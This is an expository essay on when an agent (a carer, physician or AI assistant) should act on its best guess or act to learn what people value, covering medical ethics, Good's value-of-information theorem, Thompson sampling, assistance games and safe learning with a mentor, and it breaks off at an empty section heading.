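# When to act in order to learn what people value

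## The choice between acting on a best guess and acting to learn

Physicians, carers, governments and software assistants make choices for other people without being sure what those people want. They can act on what they now believe, or they can do something partly to find out more, such as asking, watching for a while, or trying an option and seeing how it goes. Finding out usually has a downside for somebody. Computer scientists study the general form of this choice as the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. Medical ethicists have argued for half a century over the closely related question of when a doctor may enter a patient in an experiment.

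An agent's *best guess* is the option with the highest expected value under its current beliefs, ignoring anything it might learn. *Exploration* means choosing an action partly to learn what people value. *Exploration cost* is what people lose, in expectation or in fact, because the agent explored instead of taking its best guess.

Suppose a carer is choosing a weekly routine for a nursing home resident. The carer knows from long experience that Routine A is worth 7 a week, on a scale of how well the week goes by the resident's own standards. Routine B is new. It is worth 12 a week with probability 0.4 and 2 a week with probability 0.6, and the carer can find out which only by trying it. Since B averages 6, Routine A is the best guess, and trying B for a week means an expected loss of 1. The actual result will be either 5 worse or 5 better than a week of A.

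Exploration cost is easy to confuse with *regret*, another measure of loss. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019), a textbook on algorithms that learn while they act, defines an algorithm's regret as the expected reward from choosing the truly best option in every round, minus the expected reward from the options it chose. If Routine B is really worth 12 and the carer stays with A out of caution, the exploration cost is zero, but regret grows by 5 every week without anyone in the home noticing.

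### Uncertainty about facts and uncertainty about values

The carer in this example knows when the resident would get up under Routine B, who would visit and what there would be to do, but not how much these things would matter to the resident. This is *value uncertainty*, which means not knowing what someone values or how they weigh outcomes. Factual uncertainty means not knowing what an action will cause. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since judging whether a resident will enjoy a singing group is also a kind of prediction. But a carer could be an expert on singing groups and still not know how much this resident cares about company.

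*Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (2012), an article in the medical journal BMJ by Elwyn and two co-authors, uses two invented patients to show the difference between doctors getting a fact wrong and doctors misreading what a patient wants. Linda, who is 58 and healthy, has surgery for breast cancer she doesn't have, because somebody mixed up her biopsy results. Susan, who is 78 and has heart failure, does have breast cancer, and she has a mastectomy. Afterwards she talks to a friend who chose hormone therapy, expecting to die of something else before the cancer troubled her, and Susan realizes that with more thought she would have refused the operation.

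The hospital opens an inquiry into Linda's case at once. Nothing happens in Susan's, because no laboratory test exposes the mistake and she sees no point in raising it. Wrong best guesses about facts are often corrected in the ordinary course of events, but wrong ones about values may never be, so an agent has more reason to explore what people value.

Such mistakes do not seem rare. According to figures in the same article, doctors believed that 71% of patients with breast cancer rated keeping the breast as a top priority, but only 7% of patients reported this. Doctors also believed that 96% of patients considering chemotherapy rated living as long as possible as a top priority, while 59% of those patients reported this.

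What people ask for also depends on both their values and their beliefs about the facts. In one American study, nearly 90% of patients with stable heart disease who were having a procedure to open narrowed arteries believed it would lower their risk of a heart attack, although there was definitive evidence that it would not. A patient who requests that procedure reveals a mistaken belief as much as a priority. Elwyn and colleagues therefore want doctors to infer what the patient would choose if fully informed, and to treat a stated preference for a treatment as an opinion based on what the patient knows at the time.

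### Four ways to learn what someone values

An agent can reduce its uncertainty about what a person values by observing them, asking them, trying an option on them, or randomizing options across many people.

Observation usually requires giving up the least, because the agent can do it while doing what it was going to do anyway. An agent acting on its best guess can therefore learn without giving up anything to explore. How much it learns depends on what the chosen option reveals about the others, and Slivkins gives examples that range from everything to nothing. An investor who buys one stock can see at the end of the day how every other stock did. A shop that sells a song at one price learns that the customer would also have paid any lower price, but not whether they would have paid more. A news site that shows a reader one headline learns whether the reader clicked on it, but nothing about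 the headlines it held back. The carer learns even less than the news site, because another week of Routine A reveals nothing about B and the carer already knows what A is worth.

Observers also have to interpret what they see. *Values of Stakeholders Involved in Applying Surveillance Technology for People With Dementia*, a review of research in nursing homes, cites work by Kloos and colleagues in which nursing staff tended to overestimate how well residents were doing. A carer who makes this mistake will see little reason to try anything new.

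Asking takes the person's time and patience, but it can cover options nobody has tried. *Vision* (2026), a paper on AI assistants that act without waiting for a request, proposes that users could set an "asking budget", postpone questions, or mark situations in which the assistant should not interrupt. The assistant would then weigh the value of an answer against the trouble of giving it.

People's answers are also noisy. *Preference consistency* compared nursing home residents' answers to a standard inventory of everyday preferences with their answers five to seven days later. The answers matched exactly 56% of the time among veterans and 66% among other residents, although most of the rest were close. *The Change in Nursing Home Residents' Preferences Over Time* (2018) used a version of the same inventory with 255 residents and left three months between interviews. Exact agreement averaged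 59%, while agreement on whether something was important or unimportant averaged 82%. The samples differed, so the comparison is rough, but exact agreement was about as low after a week as after three months. Much of the apparent change over three months is therefore probably noise in the answers. The carer's choice depends on how much something matters to a resident, and one interview is a poor guide to that, although it gives a fair idea of whether the thing matters at all.

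When the person cannot answer, agents often ask a relative. To test how well this works, researchers give patients hypothetical scenarios ("would you want a ventilator if...") and separately ask each patient's surrogate, the person who would decide for them, to predict the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes an analysis of 16 such studies covering 2,595 pairs of surrogates and patients. A systematic review summarized in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* found that surrogates predict correctly about 68% of the time, and that discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not significantly help. *Wishes and Needs of Nursing Home Residents*, a review of studies that mostly interviewed residents, concludes that relatives and staff can add useful information but cannot replace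 the resident's own answers, even when the resident has dementia.

Trying an option also helps because people cannot always name in advance what they would like. In *Making Preference Assessments More Acceptable and Effective for People with Dementia*, Bigwood, Staples and Sharp (2026) asked four care-home residents and their carers about the residents' favourite activities, then set out items and recorded what each resident chose or used. Dorothy, aged 96, had named drawing, and her carers had named drawing and crafts. Given six items to choose from, with 30 seconds to enjoy each choice, she preferred a puzzle, colouring and Scrabble. Neither she nor her carers had named puzzles as her favourite. The other three residents' choices largely agreed with what they had said, so in this very small study asking identified most preferences, and trying the items revealed some that asking had missed.

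The trials had drawbacks that affected what the researchers learned. Dorothy wanted to know how much the researchers were selling the items for. She also picked a drawing pad and then left it unused, apparently out of politeness. Once the researchers explained that the items were already paid for and that no choice would offend anyone, she almost never picked drawing. Anna, also 96, barely touched anything in the standard sessions because she preferred to talk to the researchers. When they gave her ten minutes of conversation first, she spent on average 58% of each session with a book she had previously ignored. A resident's response to a trial week of Routine B could likewise depend on who proposes it and how.

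The stakes of this choice can be much higher in intensive care. Joynt and Schwarz (2026), in *Admission to intensive care*, discuss patients of 80 and over for whom doctors must ask both what is wrong and what matters to the patient. One way to answer both questions is a time-limited trial of intensive care. The team and the patient or family agree to treat for a fixed period, often several days, and then to continue or withdraw treatment depending on how the patient has responded. During the trial, the team learns how the illness is progressing, and a frightened patient or family has time to work out and voice what they want. However, the patient may go through several days of intensive care that they turn out not to have wanted. Joynt and Schwarz found little high-quality evidence so far that these trials produce better outcomes than routine practice.

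Randomizing across people means assigning options by chance and comparing the groups. A home with sixty residents could put thirty of them on Routine B. Some residents would then get a routine that is worse for them than their carer's best guess, and the result would be an average. Averages can still be informative about values. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* reports a British trial in which some women with abnormal menstrual bleeding received a decision aid, a tool that sets out the options and their risks, and an interview to clarify their preferences. Surgery rates fell from 48% to 38%. In a Toronto trial of a decision aid for patients with stable angina, the share preferring surgery fell from 75% to 58%. So at least one woman in ten in the British trial would have chosen differently with better information and a conversation about what she wanted. The trial could not identify which women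 these were, and finding out still takes a conversation with each patient.

### Randomized trials and the duty of care

Medical researchers use randomization mostly to settle questions of fact. They assign patients by chance to one treatment or another, often a new drug or the current standard. In a large enough trial, this makes the groups alike on average in age, severity of illness and everything else, so the treatment is the likely cause of any sizeable difference in outcomes. Researchers often also keep patients and doctors from knowing who is getting which treatment, which is called blinding, and they hold everyone to a fixed protocol.

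Acting to learn can conflict with what patients expect of a doctor. *Equipoise* (London, 2020) traces this worry to the law professor Charles Fried, who argued in 1974 that a physician owes each patient "unqualified fidelity" to that patient's health. A trial exists to produce knowledge for future patients. If a physician thinks one treatment is even slightly better for the current patient, assigning treatment at random seems to breach that duty. Ethicists usually reply by appealing to *equipoise*, uncertainty about which option is better, though they disagree about whose uncertainty counts.

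The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), the profession's main statement of research ethics, states that the search for knowledge can never take precedence over participants' rights and interests. It allows physicians to enrol their own patients only if they have good reason to believe that participation will not harm the patients' health. In separate guidance on conflicts of interest, the association acknowledges that a physician's interests as a clinician and as a researcher may differ, and it asks for safeguards that include telling the patient this.

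The carer's choice has the same structure as the physician's. According to Slivkins, the mathematics of exploration was first applied to designing medical trials that would yield useful data with as little harm to patients as possible. The important difference is who can benefit. The resident who sits through a bad week of Routine B is also the person who would have enjoyed many good weeks if B had suited them, whereas a patient who draws the worse treatment in a trial may gain nothing while strangers benefit. This makes exploring one person's values for that person's own sake easier to defend. If the home tries B on one resident in order to set the routine for everybody else, the carer is in the same position as the physician.

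### Where the comparison may fail

Patients have special authority over their own priorities, but not over whether a drug lowers blood pressure. The resident can sometimes answer the carer's question directly, or can object to the carer pursuing it. Experimenting on someone to learn what they would gladly have explained seems disrespectful even when it leaves them no worse off, and a theory that counts only gains and losses in welfare leaves this out.

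Medicine's answers also depend on experts. London defends the view that a trial is permissible when there is uncertainty in the expert community, which exists when well-informed clinicians disagree. There may be no community of experts on what one nursing home resident values. The nearest candidates are relatives and staff, and relatives guess wrong about a third of the time. Even that figure comes from comparing their guesses with patients' answers about imagined illnesses, because researchers cannot determine what an incapacitated patient wants at the time.

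People's values can also change while someone is studying them. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks. Five of the six priorities it asked about, such as comfort and independence, were stable in at least 80% of participants, but the importance of extending life was stable in only 61%. Leisure preferences seem more stable. In *The Stability of Nursing Home Residents Ratings of Importance of Recreation Preferences*, for 91% of the activities, most residents gave the same answer a year later about whether the activity was important to them. A carer who learns that a resident loves cards can therefore probably rely on it for some time, but a doctor who learned in March that a patient wanted every possible treatment should ask again in June.

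These surveys record change over time, whatever its cause. Exploration may itself change what people prefer, a problem that drug trials mostly avoid. A resident might come to like Routine B by living with it, and the carer would then have helped to produce the preference that the trial was meant to discover. The resident may also have no settled preference. *Vision* describes an assistant that can recognize when a user has no single stable preference, at which point further questions about it would only annoy the user.

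Decision theory offers a way to measure the losses from exploration, and moral argument addresses who may impose those losses on whom. Evidence about what happens in practice comes from trial records and simulations, data on patients' outcomes, surveys and experiments on attitudes, and tests of AI systems that learn from their users.

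## What decision theory says learning is worth

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a note proving that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, as long as the agent will use the information well. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the note to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer about betting on a racehorse. The horse has one chance of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given everything the bettor knows. Both figures are correct relative to their evidence, so Ayer asked why anyone should prefer the figure based on more evidence. Good answered that people who use more evidence can expect to do better. Frank Ramsey had reached much the same result in an unpublished note in the 1920s, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931.

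### Why free information cannot lower expected value

The nursing home carer is choosing between Routine A, worth 7 a week, and Routine B, worth 12 with probability 0.4 and 2 with probability 0.6. Suppose the choice covers a single week, and the carer can first ask the resident whether B would suit them. Asking has no downside, and the resident answers correctly 80% of the time. Each figure in the table is the probability of an answer multiplied by the routine's average worth when the resident gives that answer.

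| | Resident says yes (44%) | Resident says no (56%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine A | 3.08 | 3.92 | 7 |
| Routine B | 4.08 | 1.92 | 6 |
| Better routine for each answer | 4.08 | 3.92 | 8 |

A carer who doesn't ask has to pick one routine and accept its total, which is 7 at best. A carer who asks can pick the routine with the larger figure in each column. These larger figures can't add up to less than either routine's total, because each is at least as large as either routine's figure in that column.

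Good's proof makes the same argument for any number of options and results. Let g(k, j) be the probability of result k times the expected value of option j given that result. Without the information, the agent chooses the option with the largest total and expects maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j). With it, the agent chooses the best option for each result and expects Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j), which is at least as large. The two are equal when one option is best whatever the result, so information has value only if some possible result would change the decision.

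The *value of information* is the expected improvement in later decisions from learning something, before subtracting what is lost in learning it. The resident's answer is worth 8 − 7 = 1 on average, but with probability 0.12 the resident says yes although B doesn't suit them, and the carer ends up with 2 instead of 7.

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out what the proof assumes:

- The information is free.
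- Getting it changes neither the facts nor the options. Skyrms's counterexample comes from an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. He assures Abbott that it is dry because he lit it a little while ago to make sure.
- The agent expects to revise its beliefs correctly and then to choose the best option. A compulsive loser who understands the evidence perfectly and then picks the worst option gains nothing from it.
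- The agent judges an act by what it would bring about. *Evidential decision theory* instead judges an act partly by what it indicates about the world, and the theorem fails there.

Skyrms illustrates the last point with Newcomb's problem. A fairly reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if she foresaw that you would take that box alone and leave an open box containing a thousand dollars. An evidential decision theorist would refuse a free look inside the closed box because they know that after looking they would take both boxes, and taking both is evidence that the closed one is empty.

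That last assumption probably matters least to a carer. But a trial week of Routine B is not free, and living with B might change the resident's preferences, which the trial was meant to uncover.

A carer may leave a conversation with no definite new fact, only an impression that B would suit the resident. Skyrms shows that the theorem still holds in such cases if the agent now trusts its future judgement. This means that if the carer learned today that next week they would put the chance of B suiting the resident at 70%, they would put it at 70% now. A carer who expects to be charmed or worn down by the conversation doesn't meet this condition.

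### The routine over several weeks

Let T be the number of weeks the carer is choosing for, and suppose one week of Routine B reveals exactly what it is worth. A carer who acts on the best guess stays with A and gets 7T. A carer who tries B first expects 6 in the first week. After that they expect 9 a week, because they keep B if it is worth 12 and otherwise go back to A (0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 7 = 9), for a total of 6 + 9(T − 1). Compared with staying on A, trying B loses 1 in the first week and gains 2 in every later week, so it is better if T is at least 2.

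A carer who asks the free question, and tries B only after a yes, expects 8 in week one and 8.6 in each later week. In those later weeks, there is a 32% chance that the resident said yes and B suits them, which brings 12 a week. Otherwise the carer uses A, which brings 7 (0.32 × 12 + 0.68 × 7 = 8.6).

| Weeks | Stay with A | Try B at once | Ask, and try B only after a yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
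| 2 | 14 | 15 | 16.6 |
| 3 | 21 | 24 | 25.2 |
| 6 | 42 | 51 | 51 |
| 10 | 70 | 87 | 85.4 |

Asking first is better than trying B at once when T is below 6, and the two tie at T = 6. In the last row, the carer who asked ends up with less because they treated a no as final, so the result is not a counterexample to Good's theorem. After a no, B still has a one in seven chance of being worth 12. Trying it then loses about 3.57 in the first week and gains about 0.71 in each later week, so it is worthwhile when more than five later weeks remain. Beyond T = 6, the carer should therefore try B whatever the resident says.

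Asking the resident is worth 1 when one week remains, 1.6 when two remain, and 0.4 less for each further week until it is worth nothing at six. The value falls because a carer with plenty of time can learn more from a trial than from an answer that is 80% reliable. If the resident's answer were certain to be right, asking would remain worth 3 more than trying B at once, however long the stay.

### Regret, greedy learners and Thompson sampling

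Regret, unlike exploration cost, is measured against the option that is actually best. Someone who already knew what B was worth could expect 9 a week. The carer who stays with A therefore has an expected regret of 2 a week, or 2T in total. The carer who tries B at once has an expected regret of 3 in total, however long the resident stays.

A *greedy* learner always chooses the option it currently thinks is best, so it learns only about the options it chooses. In the routine example it never tries B, so with probability 0.4 it stays with the worse routine permanently.

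Bad luck can leave a greedy learner stuck with the worse option even when it starts with no favourite. Suppose a resident would enjoy the singing group nine times out of ten and gardening six times out of ten. The carer starts by considering every success rate equally likely for both activities, and the first singing session goes badly. The carer's estimate for singing falls from one half to one third, so gardening, still at one half, now looks better. A greedy carer will return to singing only if the estimate for gardening falls below one third, which never happens in about four cases out of five.

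In 1933 William R. Thompson proposed a way around this for choosing between medical treatments. In its modern form, *Thompson sampling*, the agent repeats four steps:

1. For each option, draw one possible value at random, with likelier values coming up more often.
2. Choose the option with the highest draw.
3. See how it turns out.
4. Update the beliefs about that option, and start again.

The agent therefore chooses each option with a probability equal to its chance of being the best, given the evidence so far. After the bad singing session, singing still has a one in three chance of being the better activity, so the carer would pick it again with probability one third.

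Thompson worked with two treatments. If P is the probability that treatment 1 is better and Q = 1 − P, a doctor following the rule gives treatment 1 with probability P. The chance of wrongly giving treatment 1 is then PQ, and so is the chance of wrongly giving treatment 2, for a total of 2PQ. Thompson picked the rule because it makes these two risks equal. With P = 0.4, the next patient has a 48% chance of getting the worse treatment, compared with 40% if the doctor acts on the best guess and 50% if the doctor tosses a coin. The rule therefore adds eight percentage points to this patient's risk, compared with the best guess, so that the doctor can learn.

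Thompson sampling is easy to run with many options, and the agent doesn't need to know how long it will be choosing. But ignoring how much time is left can be wasteful. Our carer would try Routine B with probability 0.4 each week until they had tried it once, so they would wait a week and a half on average. Over a long stay, this doubles the expected regret from 3 to 6. If the carer still hadn't tried B by the resident's final week, they would have a 40% chance of trying it then, with no time left to use the result.

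### Assistance games

So far the resident has only reacted to routines or answered a question, but people often want to be understood and may act to make their wishes clear. An *assistance game* is a model in which an agent shares a person's goal but does not know it, and must infer it from what the person says and does. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, list its three principles. The agent's only objective is to satisfy the person's preferences as far as possible, it is initially uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is the person's behaviour.

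Formally, the person knows a goal θ and the assistant has only a probability distribution over possible goals. Both receive the same reward, which depends on their actions and on θ. In principle, the assistant could find the best plan by working out how every future action might change its beliefs, but this takes far too much computation for most real problems.

Benavoli and colleagues prove that an assistant in such a game will always defer to a person who chooses rationally. If the person makes mistakes, the assistant will defer only if it explicitly models its own uncertainty about what they want. In the routine example, suppose the assistant offers Routine B and the resident accepts or refuses it, choosing wrongly with probability e. The expected value for one week is 9 − 5e, which beats staying with A as long as the resident errs less than 40% of the time. If the assistant instead replaces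 its uncertainty with a single prediction that B is worth 6, it will treat A as certainly better and every acceptance of B as a mistake. It will then expect deferring to someone who makes mistakes to be worse than staying with A.

Deferring is also riskier than asking, because an agent that defers has to go along with an unreliable answer that it could have discounted if it had only asked. Good's theorem does not rule out a loss from deferring.

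Some apparent mistakes may occur because a person cannot compare the options. Someone who has to choose between two such options may pick one today and the other next week. Benavoli and colleagues prove that this person will look irrational to an assistant that expects complete preferences. They propose that the assistant's model should allow for people who cannot rank two options. Otherwise the assistant may give less weight to someone's choices because they were hard to make.

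### When to ask and when to act

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the assistance game to AI assistants that receive ambiguous requests. The assistant asks a question only if the value it expects to achieve with the answer, minus a penalty for asking, exceeds the value of acting now. The penalty includes the user's effort in reading the question and replying. With one week to plan for and a penalty of c, the carer compares 8 − c for asking with 7 for acting now, and asks if c is below 1.

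The comparison changes if the person can correct the agent afterwards, because acting then also produces information. The value of acting now has to include what the agent can achieve after a correction, minus what is lost in correcting it. Suppose the carer starts the week with B, and a resident whom it doesn't suit says so at once. The carer switches to A, and the false start reduces the week's value by k. Starting with B is then worth 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × (7 − k), or 9 − 0.6k.

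If k is 0.5, the carer should start with B even if the resident predicts that it won't suit them, so there is no point in asking. If k is 2, starting with B is worth 7.8 and asking first 8.36, so the carer should ask if the trouble of asking amounts to less than 0.56. Questions are therefore most useful before actions that are hard to undo, or when the person is unlikely to complain. Elwyn and colleagues' invented patient Susan, who realized too late that she would have refused her mastectomy, is an example of both.

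Many systems instead ask whatever question would most reduce their uncertainty about the user, and stop at some threshold. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object that this ignores whether the answer matters for the task. The carer might be completely unsure of a resident's favourite colour and still have no reason to ask before choosing a routine.

Their assistant estimates these values with a language model, which proposes possible intentions, weighs them against the conversation and simulates the user's replies. It did well in tests with simulated users, but its estimate of a question's value depends on how well the model predicts the particular user. It also assumes that it will act as soon as it has an answer, so it can undervalue a question that is useful mainly because it leads to a better one.

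### What people can teach an assistant

Two sets of proofs from 2026 concern how much an assistant can learn when the person is trying to help it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) studies a person and a robot building a shape out of four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, the person places the third, and the robot places the fourth. The person wants either an L-shape, which needs one block on top and one at the side, in either order, or a second shape, which needs both at the side.

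Suppose the person wants the other shape and puts a block at the side. A robot that reads this literally assumes the person is just building. It expects someone who wants the L to place the block at the side half the time, and someone who wants the other shape to always place it there. If the robot began with probability b for the other shape, Bayes' rule raises it to 2b/(1 + b). A starting probability of 0.2 rises only to one third, so the robot finishes the L. It would also have built an L if the person had put the block on top. Whenever b starts below one third, neither placement can stop the robot from building the wrong shape.

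A *pragmatic* robot assumes that the person is choosing moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the L would put the block on top, because that move fits only the L. A block at the side therefore means the other shape, so the robot is certain after one move. The person loses nothing by signalling, because each move is also a correct step towards the shape it stands for. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that if every goal has its own signal and no signal sacrifices any value, one round of this reasoning is enough to do as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start. They call such games *action-separable*.

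The proof only works if people really choose their moves this way. Suppose four people in five want the L, and those who want it place the third block at random between top and side. The literal robot builds the wrong shape for the one person in five who wants the other shape. The pragmatic robot builds the wrong shape for half of those who want the L, which is two people in five overall. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to this kind of worry that a pragmatic robot at least responds more to what people do, which gives people more control over the result. That seems right for people who understand how the robot will interpret their moves, but it doesn't help someone who has never thought about it.

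In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask how well a person and an assistant can do over many rounds if they start without a common language. In each round, the person has a preference, which may change between rounds, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action, responds, and then sees the reward. *Assistance regret* compares the pair's total reward with that of the best fixed pair of strategies in hindsight, one for the person and one for the assistant.

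Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give both sides efficient methods that aim for 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best pair's reward. Over T rounds, the total shortfall from that target grows at most in proportion to T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the two sides agree on a code beforehand, the total shortfall grows only with the square root of T. For 10,000 rounds, T^(3/4) is 1,000 and the square root of T is 100, before multiplying by constants that depend on the number of available actions.

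No efficient method can guarantee a fraction above 63% in every such game unless RP and NP, two classes of computational problem, are equal, which most computer scientists doubt. The hard part is choosing a few signals that together cover as many of the person's preferences as possible. Some games are much easier, as the block example shows.

The guarantees also require the sequence of preferences to be fixed before play begins. If each preference can depend on earlier rounds, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that in some games regret must grow in proportion to T. With three possible preferences and two signals, the expected loss can be at least a sixth of a point per round when each round is worth at most one point. This is a worst case, in which the preferences change in whatever way most harms the pair. The preferences of a resident who slowly grows fond of a routine don't change that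 way. The carer faces a more ordinary obstacle, because the assistant in these proofs sees the true reward after every round, whereas nursing home staff tend to overestimate how well residents are doing.

### The value of moral information

An agent may also be unsure what is worth valuing, and residents cannot settle that question for it. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord apply the same calculation to this problem in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). They define *moral information* as anything that should change one's confidence in a fundamental moral claim, such as an argument or an experience. Its value is the expected moral value of the decision one would make with it, minus that of the decision one would make without it.

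In their main example, the head of a foundation has $10 million to give. A malaria charity would produce 100,000 extra years of healthy human life. A campaign to free hens from cages would improve a year of life for 380 million hens. She is 99% sure that improving hens' lives has no moral value, and thinks there is a 1% chance that each hen's better year is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. If so, the campaign is worth 3.8 million healthy human years. Its expected value is therefore 38,000 years, less than the malaria charity's 100,000, so the malaria charity is her best guess.

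If she could learn the truth about hens, there would be a 1% chance of gaining 3.7 million years by switching. That makes the information worth 37,000 years, or $3.7 million at the malaria charity's price of $100 per year gained. Moral arguments are less reliable, but if she thought the balance of philosophical opinion was right 90% of the time, learning it would still be worth about $2.3 million. At 75% reliability, it would be worth about $300,000. Below about 73%, it would be worth nothing, because she would support the malaria charity whatever the philosophers concluded.

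MacAskill and colleagues conclude that moral study can sometimes be worth a large share of a budget or a career, and they point out that foundations spend almost nothing on it. Their numbers are invented, and the steep fall between 90% and 73% suggests that the result depends heavily on reliability, which nobody knows how to measure. Unlike the carer, who can check the resident's answer against a week of Routine B, the foundation head cannot learn whether the hen campaign was morally important by running it for a year.

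The example also assumes that a year of human life has the same value on both views. Without some common measure, the foundation head cannot multiply each view's stakes by her confidence in it and add up the results. MacAskill and colleagues argue that some moral theories may lack one. They compare utilitarianism, which counts everyone's welfare equally, with prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worse off. On both theories, saving two people in identical circumstances is twice as good as saving one, so the value of saving one person might seem to be a shared unit.

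The exchange rate between prioritarian and utilitarian units depends on whom a doctor is treating. Suppose a drug gives a patient nine more years, and the prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length. For a 16-year-old, the drug adds √25 − √16 = 1 on the prioritarian scale and 9 on the utilitarian one, so one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units. For a 64-year-old, it adds √73 − √64, or about 0.54, on the prioritarian scale and the same 9 on the utilitarian one, so one prioritarian unit equals nearly 17 utilitarian units.

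MacAskill and colleagues propose *variance voting* for such cases. The decision-maker rescales the theories so that each one's values have the same spread across the options, then weights each theory by her confidence in it. They defend this as the way to give every theory an equal say. The rescaling lets her add values across theories, but it also affects the value of moral information. If the foundation head treated her two views as incomparable and applied the method to these two grants alone, being wrong would be equally serious on either view. Learning the truth would then be worth about $100,000 instead of $3.7 million, even though her confidence in the two views and the facts about hens had not changed.

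### What the calculation leaves out

An agent serving several people needs a common scale before it can add up their gains and losses, a problem economists also face when they compare how strongly different people want things. Even with a common scale, the total doesn't show who gained and who lost. For example, the formula 6 + 9(T − 1) also applies to T residents with identical tastes who each spend one week in the home. The first resident then bears the whole loss from exploration, and the later ones get all the benefit. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that work on assistance games adopts a utilitarian view of what assistants are for, and say they don't necessarily endorse it.

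Good's theorem also leaves open whether an agent is entitled to use what it learns. In *The Principle of Total Evidence*, Schurz (2024) uses Good's proof to defend the principle that people should base their beliefs on all their evidence. He then discusses this principle's apparent conflict with demands not to discriminate. An employer might predict slightly better by considering an applicant's sex and still have no right to do so.

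The carer faces this problem once the stay is longer than six weeks. Trying Routine B then has the higher expected value even after the resident has said no, because the calculation includes the no only as a forecast with a one in seven chance of being wrong. But if the resident meant it as a refusal, its accuracy does not matter, and a longer stay does not give the carer permission to go ahead.

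## How learning by acting can cause lasting harm or change the values being learned

The nursing home calculations were based on the assumptions that the carer could return to Routine A after a bad week of Routine B and that the resident would want the same things afterwards. When these assumptions are false, exploration can do harm that no later improvement makes up for, or the agent can end up measuring a preference it created.

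### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Suppose a trial week of Routine B also carries a probability q of a serious fall, after which every later week is worth 0 to the resident. Over T weeks, trying B is worth 6 + 9(T − 1)(1 − q), compared with 7T for staying with A. With ten weeks left, the trial is worthwhile if q is below 21%. For a very long stay, the limit rises only to 22%, because a longer stay increases both the benefit of finding a better routine and the loss from a fall.

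So a risk of irreparable harm doesn't rule out exploration if the agent knows roughly how large the risk is. The problem is harder when the agent has no idea which of its options is dangerous. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no evidence about which is which. No method of trial and error can guarantee a good result, because trying an action may trap the agent in Hell and avoiding it may mean missing Heaven.

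Most guarantees in learning theory don't account for lasting harm. Some researchers assume that the agent can make up for any error later, or that someone returns it to the start after each attempt. Others judge the agent only on how well it acts from the situation it has got itself into, so an agent trapped where every action is equally bad counts as performing perfectly from then on.

### Asking a mentor

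An agent that can ask for help doesn't have to learn which actions are dangerous by taking them. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that faces a new situation in each of T rounds and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Catastrophe here means any irreparable harm. Each action has some probability of avoiding it, which the agent never observes. The product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds, and its regret is the mentor's chance of doing so minus its own.

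Plaut and his co-authors want both this regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks to approach zero as T grows. They also assume *local generalization*, meaning that what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If two situations are a distance d apart, taking the mentor's action for one while in the other changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L × d, where L is a constant.

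Even with this assumption, the task is impossible in general. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the agent asks the mentor in a shrinking share of rounds, its worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning that the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own safe action, so the agent learns nothing about one section by asking about another.

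Suppose a line of length 1 is divided into 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds. In at least 90% of rounds, it is in a section it never asked about, where it guesses wrongly half the time. Each wrong guess has an average chance of 1 in 40,000 of causing catastrophe, but the agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

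The task becomes possible when the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn from examples. Formally, the set of policies the mentor might be following must have finite Littlestone dimension, which measures how varied the patterns of behaviour in the set can be. Finite VC dimension, a weaker condition, is enough if situations don't cluster too tightly. The agent keeps a weighted list of candidate policies and updates it with the mentor's answers. In familiar situations, the agent follows the list. It asks the mentor when a situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the agent is considering. The list limits how often the agent errs, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits how dangerous each error can be.

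The 2025 paper proves that an agent working this way can also earn nearly as much reward as its mentor in a world where some errors are permanent. The number of questions grows in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of rounds and n is the number of features needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, the agent asks about 32,000 questions in a million rounds if there is one feature. With ten features it asks about 534,000, which is more than half the time. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It also requires the agent to recognize unfamiliar situations perfectly, which nobody knows how to do.

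For questions about values, the natural mentor is the person concerned. The proofs show only that the agent will do about as well as its mentor, so a carer who learns from a relative also learns the relative's mistakes. Even the person concerned may not be reliable enough. Susan, the invented patient, agreed to her mastectomy and later regretted it. Plaut, Zhu and Russell think that high-stakes uses need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better not to proceed without one.

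### Limiting what any one person can lose

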